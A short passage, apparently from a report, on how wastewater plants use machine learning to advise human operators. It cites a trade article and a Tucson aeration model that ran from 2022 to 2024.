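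Drayton Valley seems to be ahead of common practice. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that plants across the United States use such models to inform operators rather than to automate the work. Plants that do automate still need operators who can take over, even after a model has run for years. *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models* describes a model that helped a treatment plant in Tucson, Arizona, use less power for aeration. It ran continually from April 2022 until July 2024 and then went offline.
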